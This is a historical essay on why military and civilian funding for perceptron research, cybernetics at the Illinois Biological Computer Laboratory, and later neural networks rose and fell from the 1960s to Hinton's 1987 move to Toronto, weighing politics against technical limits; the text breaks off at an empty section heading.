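Both men agreed that Rosenblatt ended up with too little money, but the dates count against O'Brien's explanation. Congress passed the amendment in 1969, less than two years before Rosenblatt died. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" Minsky and Papert's book, which also came out in 1969. O'Connor takes Lundahl's note of March 1963 to mean that the Navy was withdrawing its money from the perceptron, six years before the amendment. ONR apparently kept paying for Rosenblatt's smaller projects, including his research on memory,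 so it was probably ending its support only for a large machine. The amendment may have cut some of his remaining funding. If so, he lost it because his work had no direct military use, and a supporter of the Korean War with the same projects would have lost it too.

The dates also count against the clearance as an explanation. Rosenblatt already lacked one when ONR was paying for the Mark I and announcing it to the press, so still lacking one can't by itself explain why the money later shrank. Asaro reports that ONR also cut off Heinz von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois at the end of 1963, which suggests that the office was losing interest in the whole area. Yovits remembered that researchers had begun to lose interest too. He said the attitude was that Rosenblatt's device worked "in a simple way" but had no real future.

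### Two groups that gave up

The Stanford and SRI projects are the best comparison for Rosenblatt's. Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published their own learning rule in 1960, the same year as Rosenblatt. Their rule makes larger corrections for larger errors, whereas Rosenblatt's always corrects by the same amount. Widrow once took his machine, the size of a small suitcase, to Rosenblatt's laboratory and solved a small problem with it. Rosenblatt's group then tried the same problem on the Mark I and, as Widrow recalled, "had a hell of a time". Widrow blamed the Mark I's random wiring, which he thought broke up the structure of a picture. He could never persuade Rosenblatt, who believed that the retina was wired the same way.

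Widrow's group reported some success in training small networks with two adjustable layers, but it never found a rule that worked in general. Around 1965, Widrow found that a single unit without its threshold made an excellent adaptive antenna, which learned to ignore a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories later used similar methods to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow told Olazaran that one line of work was succeeding while the other frustrated him, so he pursued the successful one.

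SRI used Army money to build Minos, the largest of the early machines, with 6,600 adjustable weights. In one test, the group trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols. After 75 passes through the set, it still made about five errors per pass. The test ended because the slide projector broke, before Minos was tested on new slides, which would have been harder. "It was getting harder to do a little more each time," the group's leader, Charles Rosen, recalled. When the group's Army contract ended in January 1966, its members had already become more interested in symbolic AI.

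Widrow and SRI both moved on while Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, and neither group blamed its decision on anyone's political views. If Rosenblatt's politics had ended neural network research, their projects should have outlasted his. He was still working on a perceptron called Tobermory, named after a talking cat in a story by Saki. He wanted it to see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak and say aloud what it was. O'Brien remembered a huge collection of parts that filled a large room.

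Hardware made all these problems worse. Rosenblatt described the Mark I's motors and its panel of wires as "intolerable solutions for very large systems". SRI had no digital computer to simulate its networks on until June 1964, when the Minos project was nearly over. O'Connor adds that Rosenblatt had only a handful of pictures to train on and nowhere to store more. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an ordinary computer saved money by reusing the same small piece of circuitry. A network built as hardware needed parts for every connection, including the many that proved unnecessary.

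Better hardware would not have been enough. Cain's staff concluded in 1963 that all systems of this type shared the weakness of needing someone to adjust each picture to a standard size and orientation first. Rosenblatt had described much the same problem in his own machine. In January 1966 the photographic center awarded a new contract for automatic target recognition that left out the perceptron. Its officials noted that every system so far, including Minos, had "serious deficiencies" for practical use. They had tried the perceptron on a real task and had good reason to want it to succeed.

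### Minsky and Papert's campaign

Minsky and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science in New York. By the late 1950s they were arguing publicly at conferences, and colleagues remembered the quarrels as entertaining to watch. Minsky published criticisms of the perceptron in 1961. When Papert came to MIT in 1963, he and Minsky began the detailed study that became their book.

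Minsky and Papert both later said that research funding was one of their motives. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been "trying to get money to build bigger machines" without getting anywhere. Papert wrote in 1988 that they were driven partly by seeing funding and energy wasted on misleading attempts to use such networks in practice, and he admitted to "some hostility". Yovits complained that people at MIT disparaged everything Rosenblatt did and much of what ONR did to support him.

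The book came out too late to have ended the work at Stanford or SRI, but its arguments had circulated for years. Minsky consulted for SRI a couple of times, and in the mid-1960s the group hired his former student Bertram Raphael to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Officials probably heard the same criticisms, though no one has produced a letter in which Minsky or Papert asked an agency to refuse a grant.

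This was a struggle between scientific factions. Nothing in the recollections of either side suggests that Minsky and Papert cared what Rosenblatt thought about Korea. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote of their "political hostility" to his results, but he was describing hostility to neural networks rather than to anyone's views on government or war. If the campaign did turn funders against the perceptron, Rosenblatt would have needed a better way to train his machine or stronger allies to avoid the damage, and safer political opinions would not have helped.

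Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* probably did more to discourage newcomers than to drive anyone out of the field. Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book had "put a stop to those". He thought he and Papert had spent a year too long on it, finishing all the easy problems and leaving nothing for students to do.

### Olazaran's explanation and the case for hardware

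Minsky and Papert had proved their theorems about machines with one adjustable layer. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the approach to more layers would be sterile, and they invited others to confirm or reject it. Yet many researchers came to believe that the book had shown the whole approach to be hopeless. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) tries to explain why. Olazaran argues that the proofs did not settle the matter because both sides could interpret them in their own favor. He attributes the official version of the debate to the rise of symbolic AI, which had acquired its own authorities and its own system for allocating resources. As further evidence, he cites the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s, after which people rewrote the history.

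This explains the book's reputation well. Papert wrote in 1988 that AI researchers had been almost bound to "appropriate" the book as a proof that neural networks were universally bad, though more than half of it reported findings in the perceptron's favor. By then neural networks were popular again, so he had reason to soften the book's message. The theorems did not apply to machines with several adjustable layers, and a field with more money and computers could have disputed the judgment about those machines for longer.

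The explanation works less well for the years when people gave up. Widrow thought most of what Minsky and Papert had proved was irrelevant to him, because he was already working on more complicated networks. He stopped because he could not train them. O'Connor considers Minsky and Papert's criticism mathematically valid and blames the long delay mostly on missing engineering and mathematics. The revival is also weaker evidence than Olazaran suggests, because by then researchers had an effective method for training networks with several layers. Someone who judged in 1965 that the work was stuck could have been right at the time, even though the approach eventually succeeded.

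His account is strongest on access to machines. In the early 1960s ARPA paid for powerful computers at a few universities that favored symbolic AI, so students there could test their ideas on those computers, while neural network groups had to build theirs by hand. That advantage had nothing to do with how good the ideas were, and it might have delayed a solution to the training problem.

### Could the clearance have cost him ARPA's money?

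It is possible that an ARPA official turned Rosenblatt away because he lacked a security clearance. A program manager might have wanted to discuss secret applications, or might have preferred to avoid trouble with a man who had never been approved. The lack of a clearance might also have hurt Rosenblatt indirectly. If he could not learn what the intelligence agencies needed, he would have found it harder to offer the practical results that Denicoff thought he lacked.

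But SRI's experience makes it doubtful that a clearance would have been enough. The group had worked for the Army for more than five years when it asked ARPA to pay for a mobile robot. Rosen recalled that persuading the agency took a year and a half to two years. He told Olazaran this was because the group was known for perceptrons, and some of the people they had to convince "didn't like perceptrons". The group got the money for a project in symbolic AI. An official who disliked perceptrons that much would probably have rejected Rosenblatt's proposal even if someone else had signed it.

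No source found so far shows that ARPA rejected Rosenblatt because he had no clearance. Yovits described the clearance problem but did not connect it with ARPA, and Denicoff, who knew that ARPA had not funded Rosenblatt, gave a different reason. Evidence might still turn up in a rejected proposal with an official's comments, or in Rosenblatt's security file, which might at least show whether he ever applied for a clearance.

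## Why did symbolic AI keep its military money when a leading cybernetics laboratory lost it?

Symbolic AI kept its military money mainly because its patron, ARPA's computing office, was rich, wanted the computing that came with the research, and could describe military uses for it. The office funded groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie. The Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, the leading American center for cybernetics in the 1960s, relied on a much smaller Air Force office. Around the end of 1969, that office lost the two officials who had backed the laboratory, just as Congress limited Pentagon research money to work with a military purpose. Opposition to the Vietnam War led to that limit, so politics contributed to the laboratory's end, but the researchers' own views seem to have mattered much less.

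### Large grants and few questions

When J. C. R. Licklider took over ARPA's new computing office in 1962, most people used a computer by handing in a stack of punched cards and coming back hours later for the results. He wanted time-sharing, which lets many people use one machine from separate terminals and get answers within seconds. AI researchers wanted it too, because a program that proves theorems or analyzes sentences needs many small corrections. John McCarthy had proposed a time-sharing system at MIT in 1959. Licklider could therefore use the same grant to fund both AI and the kind of computing he wanted military commanders to have.

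Licklider's best-known grant went to Project MAC at MIT, which began on July 1, 1963, according to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, part of an online course. Histories of the field usually put the first grant at about $2.2 million and later support at about $3 million a year into the 1970s. Marvin Minsky's AI group shared this money with the time-sharing project. ARPA also supported Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's group at Carnegie, and the laboratory McCarthy started after moving to Stanford. Licklider called such places "centers of excellence". They got broad support for years instead of separate grants for narrow tasks.

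The Illinois laboratory never worked on this scale. Its largest funding request in its last years was $917,841 over four years, or about $230,000 a year.

ARPA's computing office had only a few staff, and they came from the same circle of researchers they funded. Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider in 1964, and Lawrence Roberts, who ran the office from 1969, both had doctorates from MIT. An official could approve a project after some conversations and a short proposal, without outside review. This helped AI a good deal, because reviewers might well have objected. According to the National Research Council, few areas of computer science have caused as much dispute as AI since the 1950s. A laboratory on good terms with the office could hire people and buy a computer before it had results, and could expect to survive an early failure. Researchers the office did not know had no open competition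 to enter.

The Illinois laboratory apparently never had an ARPA grant. Licklider came from Wiener's circle, so the word "cybernetics" is unlikely to have put him off. A likelier reason is that the laboratory built one-of-a-kind analog machines, which represent numbers with physical quantities such as electric current, while ARPA was funding interactive digital computing. Asaro points out that two hand-built copies of such a machine might behave very differently, which made experiments hard to repeat.

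### The politics of the people ARPA paid

Some of ARPA's leading AI researchers had backgrounds that would have worried a loyalty board in 1950. McCarthy's parents had been active Communists in the 1930s. Seymour Papert had campaigned against apartheid as a student in South Africa, and in London in the 1950s he belonged to the circle around *Socialist Review*, a revolutionary socialist magazine. Simon recalled in his 1991 memoir that government investigators had questioned his loyalty because of people he had known when he was young, but he still became a consultant to RAND, the Air Force's main research contractor.

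The usual accounts of these men's careers don't mention ARPA refusing them a grant for political reasons. ARPA's university AI work was largely unclassified, as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron research for the Navy had been, so most of it required no security clearance. Papert also joined a group that was already funded, so ARPA did not have to make a separate decision about him.

Researchers who opposed military projects did not lose their positions either. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early conversation program, at MIT in the mid-1960s with support from Project MAC. In a 1976 book he attacked ARPA's speech research, partly because he expected governments to use it to monitor telephone calls, but he remained a professor at MIT. Minsky, by contrast, told the journalist Steven Levy for the 1984 book *Hackers* that he preferred military money to money from a civilian department because military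 officials were clear about what they wanted.

These cases count against the claim that ARPA chose AI researchers by their politics, but they are weaker evidence than they look. McCarthy's parents were Communists, but he moved to the right in later life, and an official who met him in the 1960s would have had little reason to doubt his loyalty. The loyalty investigations had passed their peak by the time ARPA's office opened. Researchers who objected to military money as strongly as Wiener did would not have applied for it. Those ARPA funded had to accept the Pentagon as a patron, but ARPA doesn't seem to have required them to support the Pentagon's wars.

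### The protests on campus

By the late 1960s many students and some scientists wanted the Pentagon off campus. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* describes how critical scientists organized during the Vietnam War and confronted colleagues who advised the Pentagon. In April 1969 students occupied a Stanford electronics laboratory that did classified work. Stanford then moved to end classified research on campus, and in 1970 it separated from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). At MIT, according to Levy, the AI laboratory put up barricades against demonstrators, although many of its programmers opposed the war.

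Illinois also had protests. In October 1969, about 9,000 people marched to a park in Champaign, according to Prutzer (2017), in *WUC, Page 15*. A few months later, the student newspaper reported that the Pentagon would use much of the time on ILLIAC IV, a very large computer that the university was designing with ARPA's money. Further protests led ARPA to put the computer at a NASA center in California instead, but ARPA still paid for it.

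### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate and a critic of the Vietnam War, thought that the Pentagon paid for too much university science and that civilian agencies should pay for more of it. His amendment became section 203 of the defense authorization for fiscal 1970 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 91-121*, 1969), which President Nixon signed on November 19, 1969. The law authorized about $7.2 billion for military research and development, and section 203 barred spending any of it on research projects without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

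This law required the Pentagon to judge research by its use, regardless of who did it. The National Science Foundation's authorization act, signed the day before, dealt with the conduct of students and university employees. It required a university to investigate before cutting off anyone's funds. If the university found after a hearing that a student or employee had willfully broken its rules and contributed to a serious disruption there, it had to stop that person's payments from the foundation's programs for two years. The act protected students' spoken opinions.

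The amendment's strict wording lasted less than a year. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), signed on October 7, required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" and left the judgment to the secretary of defense. Almost any work on computers could meet that condition if the secretary wanted it to. The law's next section called for more government spending on basic science and for the National Science Foundation to provide a larger share of the support, but it provided no money. U.S. Congress' *2020 US Code* (2020) still required that research be of potential interest to the Pentagon.

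Even so, the strict version ended some projects. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, to review how the Pentagon was applying the clause. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) found that nobody had decided what would happen to government equipment in the disqualified projects. Navy and Air Force officials planned to leave it in place until someone else needed it or it was clear that the university could not find another sponsor. They evidently expected some of the work to continue with other funding.

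The clause probably also had effects that no audit would have found, because an official who had to explain the military purpose of every grant could save trouble by not renewing those for abstract research. Historians of the Illinois laboratory note the irony that an antiwar measure did the most harm to the military grants least connected with war.

### Twenty-five grants

Heinz von Foerster opened the Biological Computer Laboratory on January 1, 1958. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) lists the laboratory's 25 grants and their sponsors. The Air Force gave 15, including 11 through its Office of Scientific Research. The Navy and the Army gave one each. Civilian agencies gave six, for subjects that included the production of white blood cells, and private foundations gave two. The university covered only a fraction of the costs, and the laboratory had to pay even its secretary out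 of research money.

The dates in this list complicate the usual story, because the laboratory lost an Army contract and a large part of its Air Force support before the Mansfield Amendment became law in November 1969. It had six grants at the start of that year, and five ended between March and September. The Air Force's research office replaced two, so the laboratory had three at the start of 1970. A year later it had one. Funders may have anticipated the amendment in some cases, since Congress debated it for months. The Navy had already stopped funding the laboratory by the end of 1963, and Müller's list has its contract ending even earlier, in July 1961.

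Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, who ran the information sciences program at the Air Force's research office and had supported unconventional work for years, then left. For this episode, Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory* relies on the memories of Ernst von Glasersfeld, who led a language research group at the University of Georgia. Swanson had been planning a center for cognitive science in Georgia, with the Illinois group taking part. Late in 1969, she and Wooster told Glasersfeld that they would renew his contract with more money and that he could hire at least one more person. On January 6, 1970, he came back from vacation to find a telegram from Washington informing him that there had been no money since December, which left him and three employees with no idea what to do.

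The telegram went to Georgia, but it is relevant to Illinois because the same officials had funded both groups. Glasersfeld thought the Air Force had forced Wooster and Swanson out mainly because they were civilians in a military office. If so, neither cybernetics nor anyone's opinion of the war was the main reason for the dismissals. He was recalling this decades later, and the Air Force may have had reasons it did not give him.

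The budget may also have contributed. Congress authorized about $3.16 billion for Air Force research and development in the 1969 law and $2.81 billion in the 1970 law, a drop of 11 percent. The amount for the defense agencies, the category that included ARPA, rose slightly, from $450.2 million to $452.8 million. Most of this money went to weapons, so the totals can't explain the loss of one small grant. But they suggest that being funded by the Air Force rather than ARPA put the Illinois laboratory at a disadvantage that year.

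### Four years of refusals

In July 1970 von Foerster wrote to Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher who had worked at the laboratory since 1961, that he was going to Washington nearly every second week to look for money. He said old doors there were closing and new ones stayed open only briefly. In August the Air Force turned down a proposal from Günther, who studied logic with more values than true and false. Günther began to spend more of his time in Hamburg.

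Yet in October 1970 the same Air Force office started a new two-year grant for von Foerster's project on "direct access intelligence systems", a database that people could question in ordinary language. The two decisions make sense if the office was judging projects by their usefulness to the Air Force. Officials who had to justify their spending could explain why the Air Force might want to question a computer in English, but Günther's logic was much harder to defend. The laboratory was still receiving Air Force money in September 1972, almost three years after the amendment became law, so the amendment did not simply cut it off.

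The National Science Foundation was the obvious replacement, since Congress had just named it to take on more basic research. In February 1972 von Foerster and his colleagues sent it their largest proposal. They wanted to put terminals where people lived and worked. A user would type a question, and the system would give an answer or ask a further question that led toward one. The system would add every question to its database. The plan reminds Müller of early noncommercial ideas for the internet, and von Foerster told him that the chances of success had been "extremely good". That was optimistic, because natural-language systems of the time worked only in very small domains.

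The surviving reviews from this period were unfavorable, and each reviewer objected from a different discipline. A specialist in perception thought the proposed machines could not handle what was already known about human cognition. Another reviewer, apparently a computer expert, wanted a different programming language, and a third, probably a social scientist, doubted that research on cognition would be much use to society. The harshest reviewer knew the work of Papert and Terry Winograd at MIT, and found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". None of the objections Müller quotes is political. A panel like this is hard on a project that crosses several fields, because each expert sees the weaknesses in how it treats their own subject. ARPA's researchers seldom had to face such a panel.

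The foundation declined. Hutchinson, in *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*, thinks this made the laboratory's end certain. A smaller proposal to the Air Force that June, for $99,906, also failed. By August von Foerster had one assistant left and was paying her salary and all other expenses himself. In May 1973 he met the director of the last government office that had not refused him, and learned that it did not intend to help. The laboratory's final grant, for a book called *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, came from POINT, a San Francisco foundation from which it had requested $16,000.

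Sources date the laboratory's end between 1974 and 1976, partly because they refer to different events. The last grant ran out in August 1974, and von Foerster arranged to retire that fall. Hutchinson ends the laboratory's history in 1975. The University of Illinois gives 1976, which fits Müller's report that winding everything down for the remaining doctoral students took two more years.

### Did the amendment close the laboratory?

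In *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, Stuart Umpleby (2008) mostly blames the amendment. He describes it as an attempt to reduce campus unrest, and says it cut off money for research without a military mission, including the laboratory's. Müller gave much the same explanation in 2000, but in his later article he treated the amendment as part of the background and called the crisis an immediate result of the changes at the Air Force's research office.

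The later explanation seems better because it accounts for the timing and for the promises to Glasersfeld. Wooster and Swanson were planning to spend more when the amendment was about to pass or had just passed, so they apparently thought it would not stop them. Their successors had no history with the laboratory, and the amendment gave them a respectable reason to decline. It is hard to say whether the change of officials or the amendment mattered more, since an official who believed in the work might have found a military use for it, and without the new rule the funding might have been renewed out of habit.

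Neither explanation deals much with the research, which had changed a great deal. In its early years the laboratory built machines that sensed shapes and sounds. By 1970 its members were increasingly interested in how an observer comes to know anything. Müller estimates that the share of publications with an immediate practical use fell over time, and Hutchinson writes that von Foerster had trouble keeping his Pentagon sponsors interested even in the language project. Money was already moving to AI, robotics and computer science, where cybernetic ideas had found more direct uses. The laboratory would probably have struggled over the next decade whatever the funding rules were.

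### A laboratory full of radicals

The Illinois laboratory was also much more visibly part of the counterculture than most military contractors. According to Hutchinson, it took in draft resisters, antiwar activists and women students who found it friendlier than other engineering laboratories. In the fall of 1968, 70 students enrolled in a problem-solving course that von Foerster taught with the composer Herbert Brün and others. The course led to *The Whole University Catalog* (1969), which students filled with whatever they liked, including local advice, poetry and a good deal of mockery of the university.

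Illinois state senator William Horsley, who chaired a legislative committee on campus unrest, called von Foerster to testify about the book in September 1970. According to a historian's summary of the testimony, quoted in Prutzer's *Interdisciplinarity and the BCL*, the book told students how to start a riot, find marijuana and cheat parking meters. Horsley called it "dirty, filthy material", according to Hutchinson's *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013). Von Foerster later recalled that only tenure had saved his job.

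The Air Force's new grant to the laboratory began on October 1, about a week after the student newspaper reported on the hearings, which suggests that the Pentagon wasn't punishing the laboratory for its politics. The grants had also started to disappear in the spring of 1969, well before the hearings. Nor does the Air Force appear to have worried much about von Foerster's work in Germany during the Second World War. He had done physics research there directed toward weapons, though no military application of his own results is known.

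The catalog probably did more harm at the university. Administrators could tolerate the laboratory's habits while it brought in outside money, and von Foerster remembered it as their "milking cow". Once the contracts ended, the university would have had to pay for the work itself, and by then the laboratory had embarrassed it in front of the legislature that set its budget. When von Foerster told the head of his department in 1974 that he was leaving, he thought he heard a sigh of relief. Still, the university had never paid for most of the research, and it probably would not have started even if the laboratory had behaved better.

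Von Foerster's wife, Mai, followed national politics closely and feared Nixon's reelection in 1972. After the election she wrote to the Günthers that it was easy to blame Nixon for what was happening at the university, "but probably he is just a symptom". She thought the university was turning into a corporation and had lost interest in anything adventurous.

### New reasons for the same research

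Prutzer argues that the two fields fared differently because AI research met the amendment's requirement and the laboratory's theoretical work did not. This is broadly right, but a program that plans a robot's movements or analyzes a sentence has no obvious military function, so AI researchers and their program managers had to describe one.

The robotics group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) is a good example. In the 1960s SRI proposed a program of research on "intelligent automata". The proposal's foreword justified it on scientific grounds, citing recent advances in pattern recognition, learning systems and information processing. The resulting robot, Shakey, rolled slowly around a few rooms and pushed boxes. When ARPA lost interest in it in the early 1970s, the group proposed a computer-based consultant that would talk a novice through the repair of an air compressor. This let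 the researchers keep working on planning, vision and language, and the armed services could see a use for it because they had a great deal of equipment and many inexperienced mechanics.

SRI's next system came close to what von Foerster had wanted to build, a computer that citizens could question about the problems of society. *Developing a Natural Language Interface to Complex Data*, published by Gary Hendrix and colleagues in 1978, describes a program called LADDER, which ARPA funded. Naval officers could type a question in English about the position or condition of a Navy ship, and the program would find the answer in databases on several computers. LADDER was also far easier to build than von Foerster's system, because people ask a limited range of questions about ships. Even so, an Illinois proposal about ships would have had a better chance with the Air Force than one about participatory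 democracy.

The Illinois group tried to become more practical. Its last proposals promised social benefits and computer systems that people could use, but Müller notes that agencies refused even those. By planning its work to serve citizens, the group had turned from the funders it knew to a civilian agency where it had few allies.

AI researchers kept their ARPA money, but George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, pressed them to explain what the armed services would get for it. The older habit of funding good people and leaving them alone became much harder to defend. By then the amendment's strict wording had been gone for years. Heilmeier thought ARPA should produce useful results, and he might well have asked for them without any law.

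### Did military money change the science?

Paul Forman, a historian of physics, argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that military money had changed what American physicists studied after the Second World War. In his account, they turned toward techniques and devices that the armed services could use, such as atomic clocks and the maser, a forerunner of the laser. Physicists believed they were using military money to pursue their own interests, but Forman thought they were largely deceiving themselves.

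Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that the claim that military money diverted physicists assumes there was a purer physics to divert them from. In his view, physics is whatever physicists do, and no one can know what they would have done with a different funder. The military had also paid for work with little prospect of practical use, including particle accelerators, and physicists had a large say in what it funded.

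The Illinois laboratory fits poorly with Forman's argument. The military was its main funder for more than a decade, while its research moved steadily away from anything the military could use. Gotthard Günther spent most of the 1960s there working on exotic logic with Air Force money. Symbolic AI's interests also predated ARPA. The Dartmouth proposal, which went to a private foundation three years before the agency existed, already included language and learning among its topics. But military money already supported some of this work, since Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist ran on a RAND computer that the Air Force had paid for.

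Forman's argument fits the 1970s better. SRI's researchers went from a robot in an office to equipment repair and then to Navy databases, and it's hard to believe they would have chosen ships on their own, though most of the technical problems were ones they already cared about. Military funding had a larger effect on which groups could continue. ARPA paid to train many of the students who went on to run AI laboratories, while the Illinois laboratory's last students finished their degrees as it closed. Funding can change a field a great deal in this way without any individual researcher giving in to a patron.

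Kevles's objection still applies because no American civilian agency offered AI researchers money on ARPA's scale in the 1960s, so nobody knows what they would have studied with comparable civilian funding. Computer scientists continued to debate the question. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* reported on a study by a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. The committee found both good and bad news in how federal money was shaping computer science research, and it counted the continued increase in funding as the good news.

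## How did neural networks survive until they worked?

Neural networks survived from 1970 to 2012 because the research was cheap enough for a changing collection of patrons to support, and because a few people refused to give it up. The best known of them, Geoffrey Hinton, left the United States for Canada in 1987, partly over politics. Canadian money helped, especially after 2004, but the US Navy had already helped to pay for some of the most important work, and other groups kept going without Canadian help. The networks also could not beat their rivals until there was much more data and computing power. The popular version of the story, in which Hinton's refusal of Pentagon money and a generous Canadian institute saved deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), leaves out these other causes.

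### Alone in the 1970s

A few researchers kept working on neural networks after the perceptron's decline. Olazaran names James Anderson and Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, among others. Many of them studied memory or the brain, so they could look for support outside AI. A typical project was an associative memory, which stores many patterns in the same set of connections and can recover a whole pattern from a part. The psychologist David Rumelhart told Olazaran that the researchers were "pretty much in isolation, and pretty much not very visible".

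In an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton recalled starting his doctorate there in 1972, when it had the only well-funded AI center in Britain. His networks ran on a computer with 64 kilobytes of main memory, shared by about 40 researchers. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on neural networks but had just switched to symbolic AI, and their meetings often became shouting matches. Hinton kept promising to switch too if he got no results in six months, then asking for six more. He now thinks he survived only because his father and Longuet-Higgins were both fellows of the Royal Society, which would have made it embarrassing to get rid of him.

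In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for the British government's research council that was so critical of AI that the field nearly disappeared from British universities. Hinton remembers that there were hardly any faculty jobs in AI when he was finishing his thesis. But Lighthill was mainly criticizing symbolic AI, and Hinton says he basically agrees with the report. The report hurt his job prospects because he belonged to an AI department, even though he rejected most of its work.

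### The San Diego group

Hinton found a place at a psychology laboratory in California. According to the Golden Goose Award, a prize for federally funded research with unexpected benefits, Rumelhart and his colleague James McClelland each had a National Science Foundation grant in the late 1970s to study how context helps people recognize letters. Don Norman, the laboratory's senior scientist, had money from the private Sloan Foundation for a program to bring in young researchers from several fields. The program rejected Hinton at first, then called with an offer two hours after he had accepted another job.

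In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organized a small meeting in San Diego for people who had been doing similar work without knowing it. A research group on "parallel distributed processing" grew out of these contacts. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which had once funded the perceptron, and a private foundation each paid for part of the group's work.

The System Development Foundation also gave Hinton $350,000. Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015), quoting a magazine article, reports that a stranger named Charles Smith called Hinton and said he was looking for speculative projects that would either fail or take a very long time to succeed.

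The foundation's money came indirectly from the Air Force, but it went to speculative civilian research, and no military officer chose the projects. Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records* explains that the RAND Corporation set up a software company in 1956, and that the Air Force gave it contracts without competition for ten years. When the company decided in 1969 to make a profit, officials objected that taxpayers had in effect paid to start it. As a compromise, a foundation took most of the shares and promised to give away the proceeds. It sold the company in December 1980 and had spent the money by 1988. Its trustees wanted to support important projects that other funders were unlikely to accept, and one of their eight subjects was computers that did not follow the standard design.

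### A way to train the middle layer

In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and the mathematician Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Others had explored similar ideas, but they developed the method systematically and showed what it could do. They thanked the System Development Foundation and ONR for financial support.

Backpropagation corrects the units in the middle of a network, which Rosenblatt's rule could not do. Its units respond gradually instead of switching on or off, so a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when it should give 1, and two middle units connect to it with weights of 2 and 1. A small rise in the first unit's signal would raise the output twice as much as the same rise in the second's, so the method assigns the first unit twice as much of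 the error. It then uses these shares to adjust the connections leading into the middle units, and repeats the calculation for any earlier layers.

Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, backpropagation isn't guaranteed to find a perfect set of weights when one exists. Critics expected it to get stuck on poor solutions. Hinton complained to the University of Edinburgh that people believed this for many years without checking.

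Hinton did this work at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he had become a professor in 1982. Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, thought neural networks were nonsense but wanted one person to work on them in case he was wrong. Hinton recalls that he and Newell had very different politics but got along well. Hinton's socialism evidently did not prevent him from getting a job at one of the AI departments the Pentagon most favored.

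### The Pentagon comes back

In the mid-1980s the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, was spending heavily on symbolic AI. According to a report cited by Olazaran, Rumelhart and McClelland's group told the agency in 1986 that neural networks had received far too little money for at least a decade. DARPA began a study of neural networks in October 1987. Bernard Widrow, who in the 1960s had given up trying to train layered networks, directed it. The study's sponsor, Jasper Lupo, ran a project on automatic target recognition, much the same task that intelligence officials had tried the perceptron on.

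The study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million program, though Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. Lupo announced that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months, which cut planned spending from about $49 million a year to $14 million. One of the program's three aims was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other established methods on tasks such as recognizing targets and continuous speech.

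Fields, a DARPA official, admitted that the program was a gamble. Small networks had done little on small problems, and DARPA hoped that large networks would do a great deal on large problems, though Fields said the theory was "not good enough to support that statement". DARPA funded the work for a little over two years, but the hope wasn't borne out until more than 20 years later.

By 1989 ONR, the Air Force's research office, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health all had neural network programs. European governments and Japanese companies were investing too. So many American agencies started funding the field between 1987 and 1989 that it is hard to argue it needed rescuing from American indifference.

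### Why Hinton left

Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in July 1987, three months before DARPA's study began. He has given several reasons for the move. Onstad (2018), in the Toronto Life profile *Mr. Robot*, calls him a proud socialist who was troubled by US foreign policy under Ronald Reagan, especially in Central America, where his government was backing rebels in Nicaragua. Hinton and his wife Rosalind planned to adopt two children from South America and did not want to raise them in a country involved in a Latin American war. Hinton also disliked that the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research.

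Geoffrey Hinton said he and his wife moved to Canada partly because she loathed Reagan, according to *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023). The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton* gives his opposition to using AI in combat as another motive. "I came to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship," he said in *Reach 2025* (Do, 2025), a publication of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). He told Global News that he also liked Canadian society and its funding for basic research.

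These accounts emphasize different things, perhaps because of who was asking. Hinton mentioned the fellowship to the institute that gave it to him, and Canadian society to a Canadian broadcaster. All of the accounts date from 30 years or more after the move. But they are compatible, and "partly" is probably the most accurate word in any of them, since the couple had a political reason to leave and CIFAR gave them somewhere to go.

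None of the accounts mentions an American patron turning Hinton away because he was a socialist. Instead, Hinton applied a political test to his patrons. He had not entirely avoided military money, since ONR had supported the backpropagation paper a year earlier. He seems to have objected to depending on the Pentagon for a whole career, and that kind of objection is easier to act on with another offer.

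### Small money in Toronto

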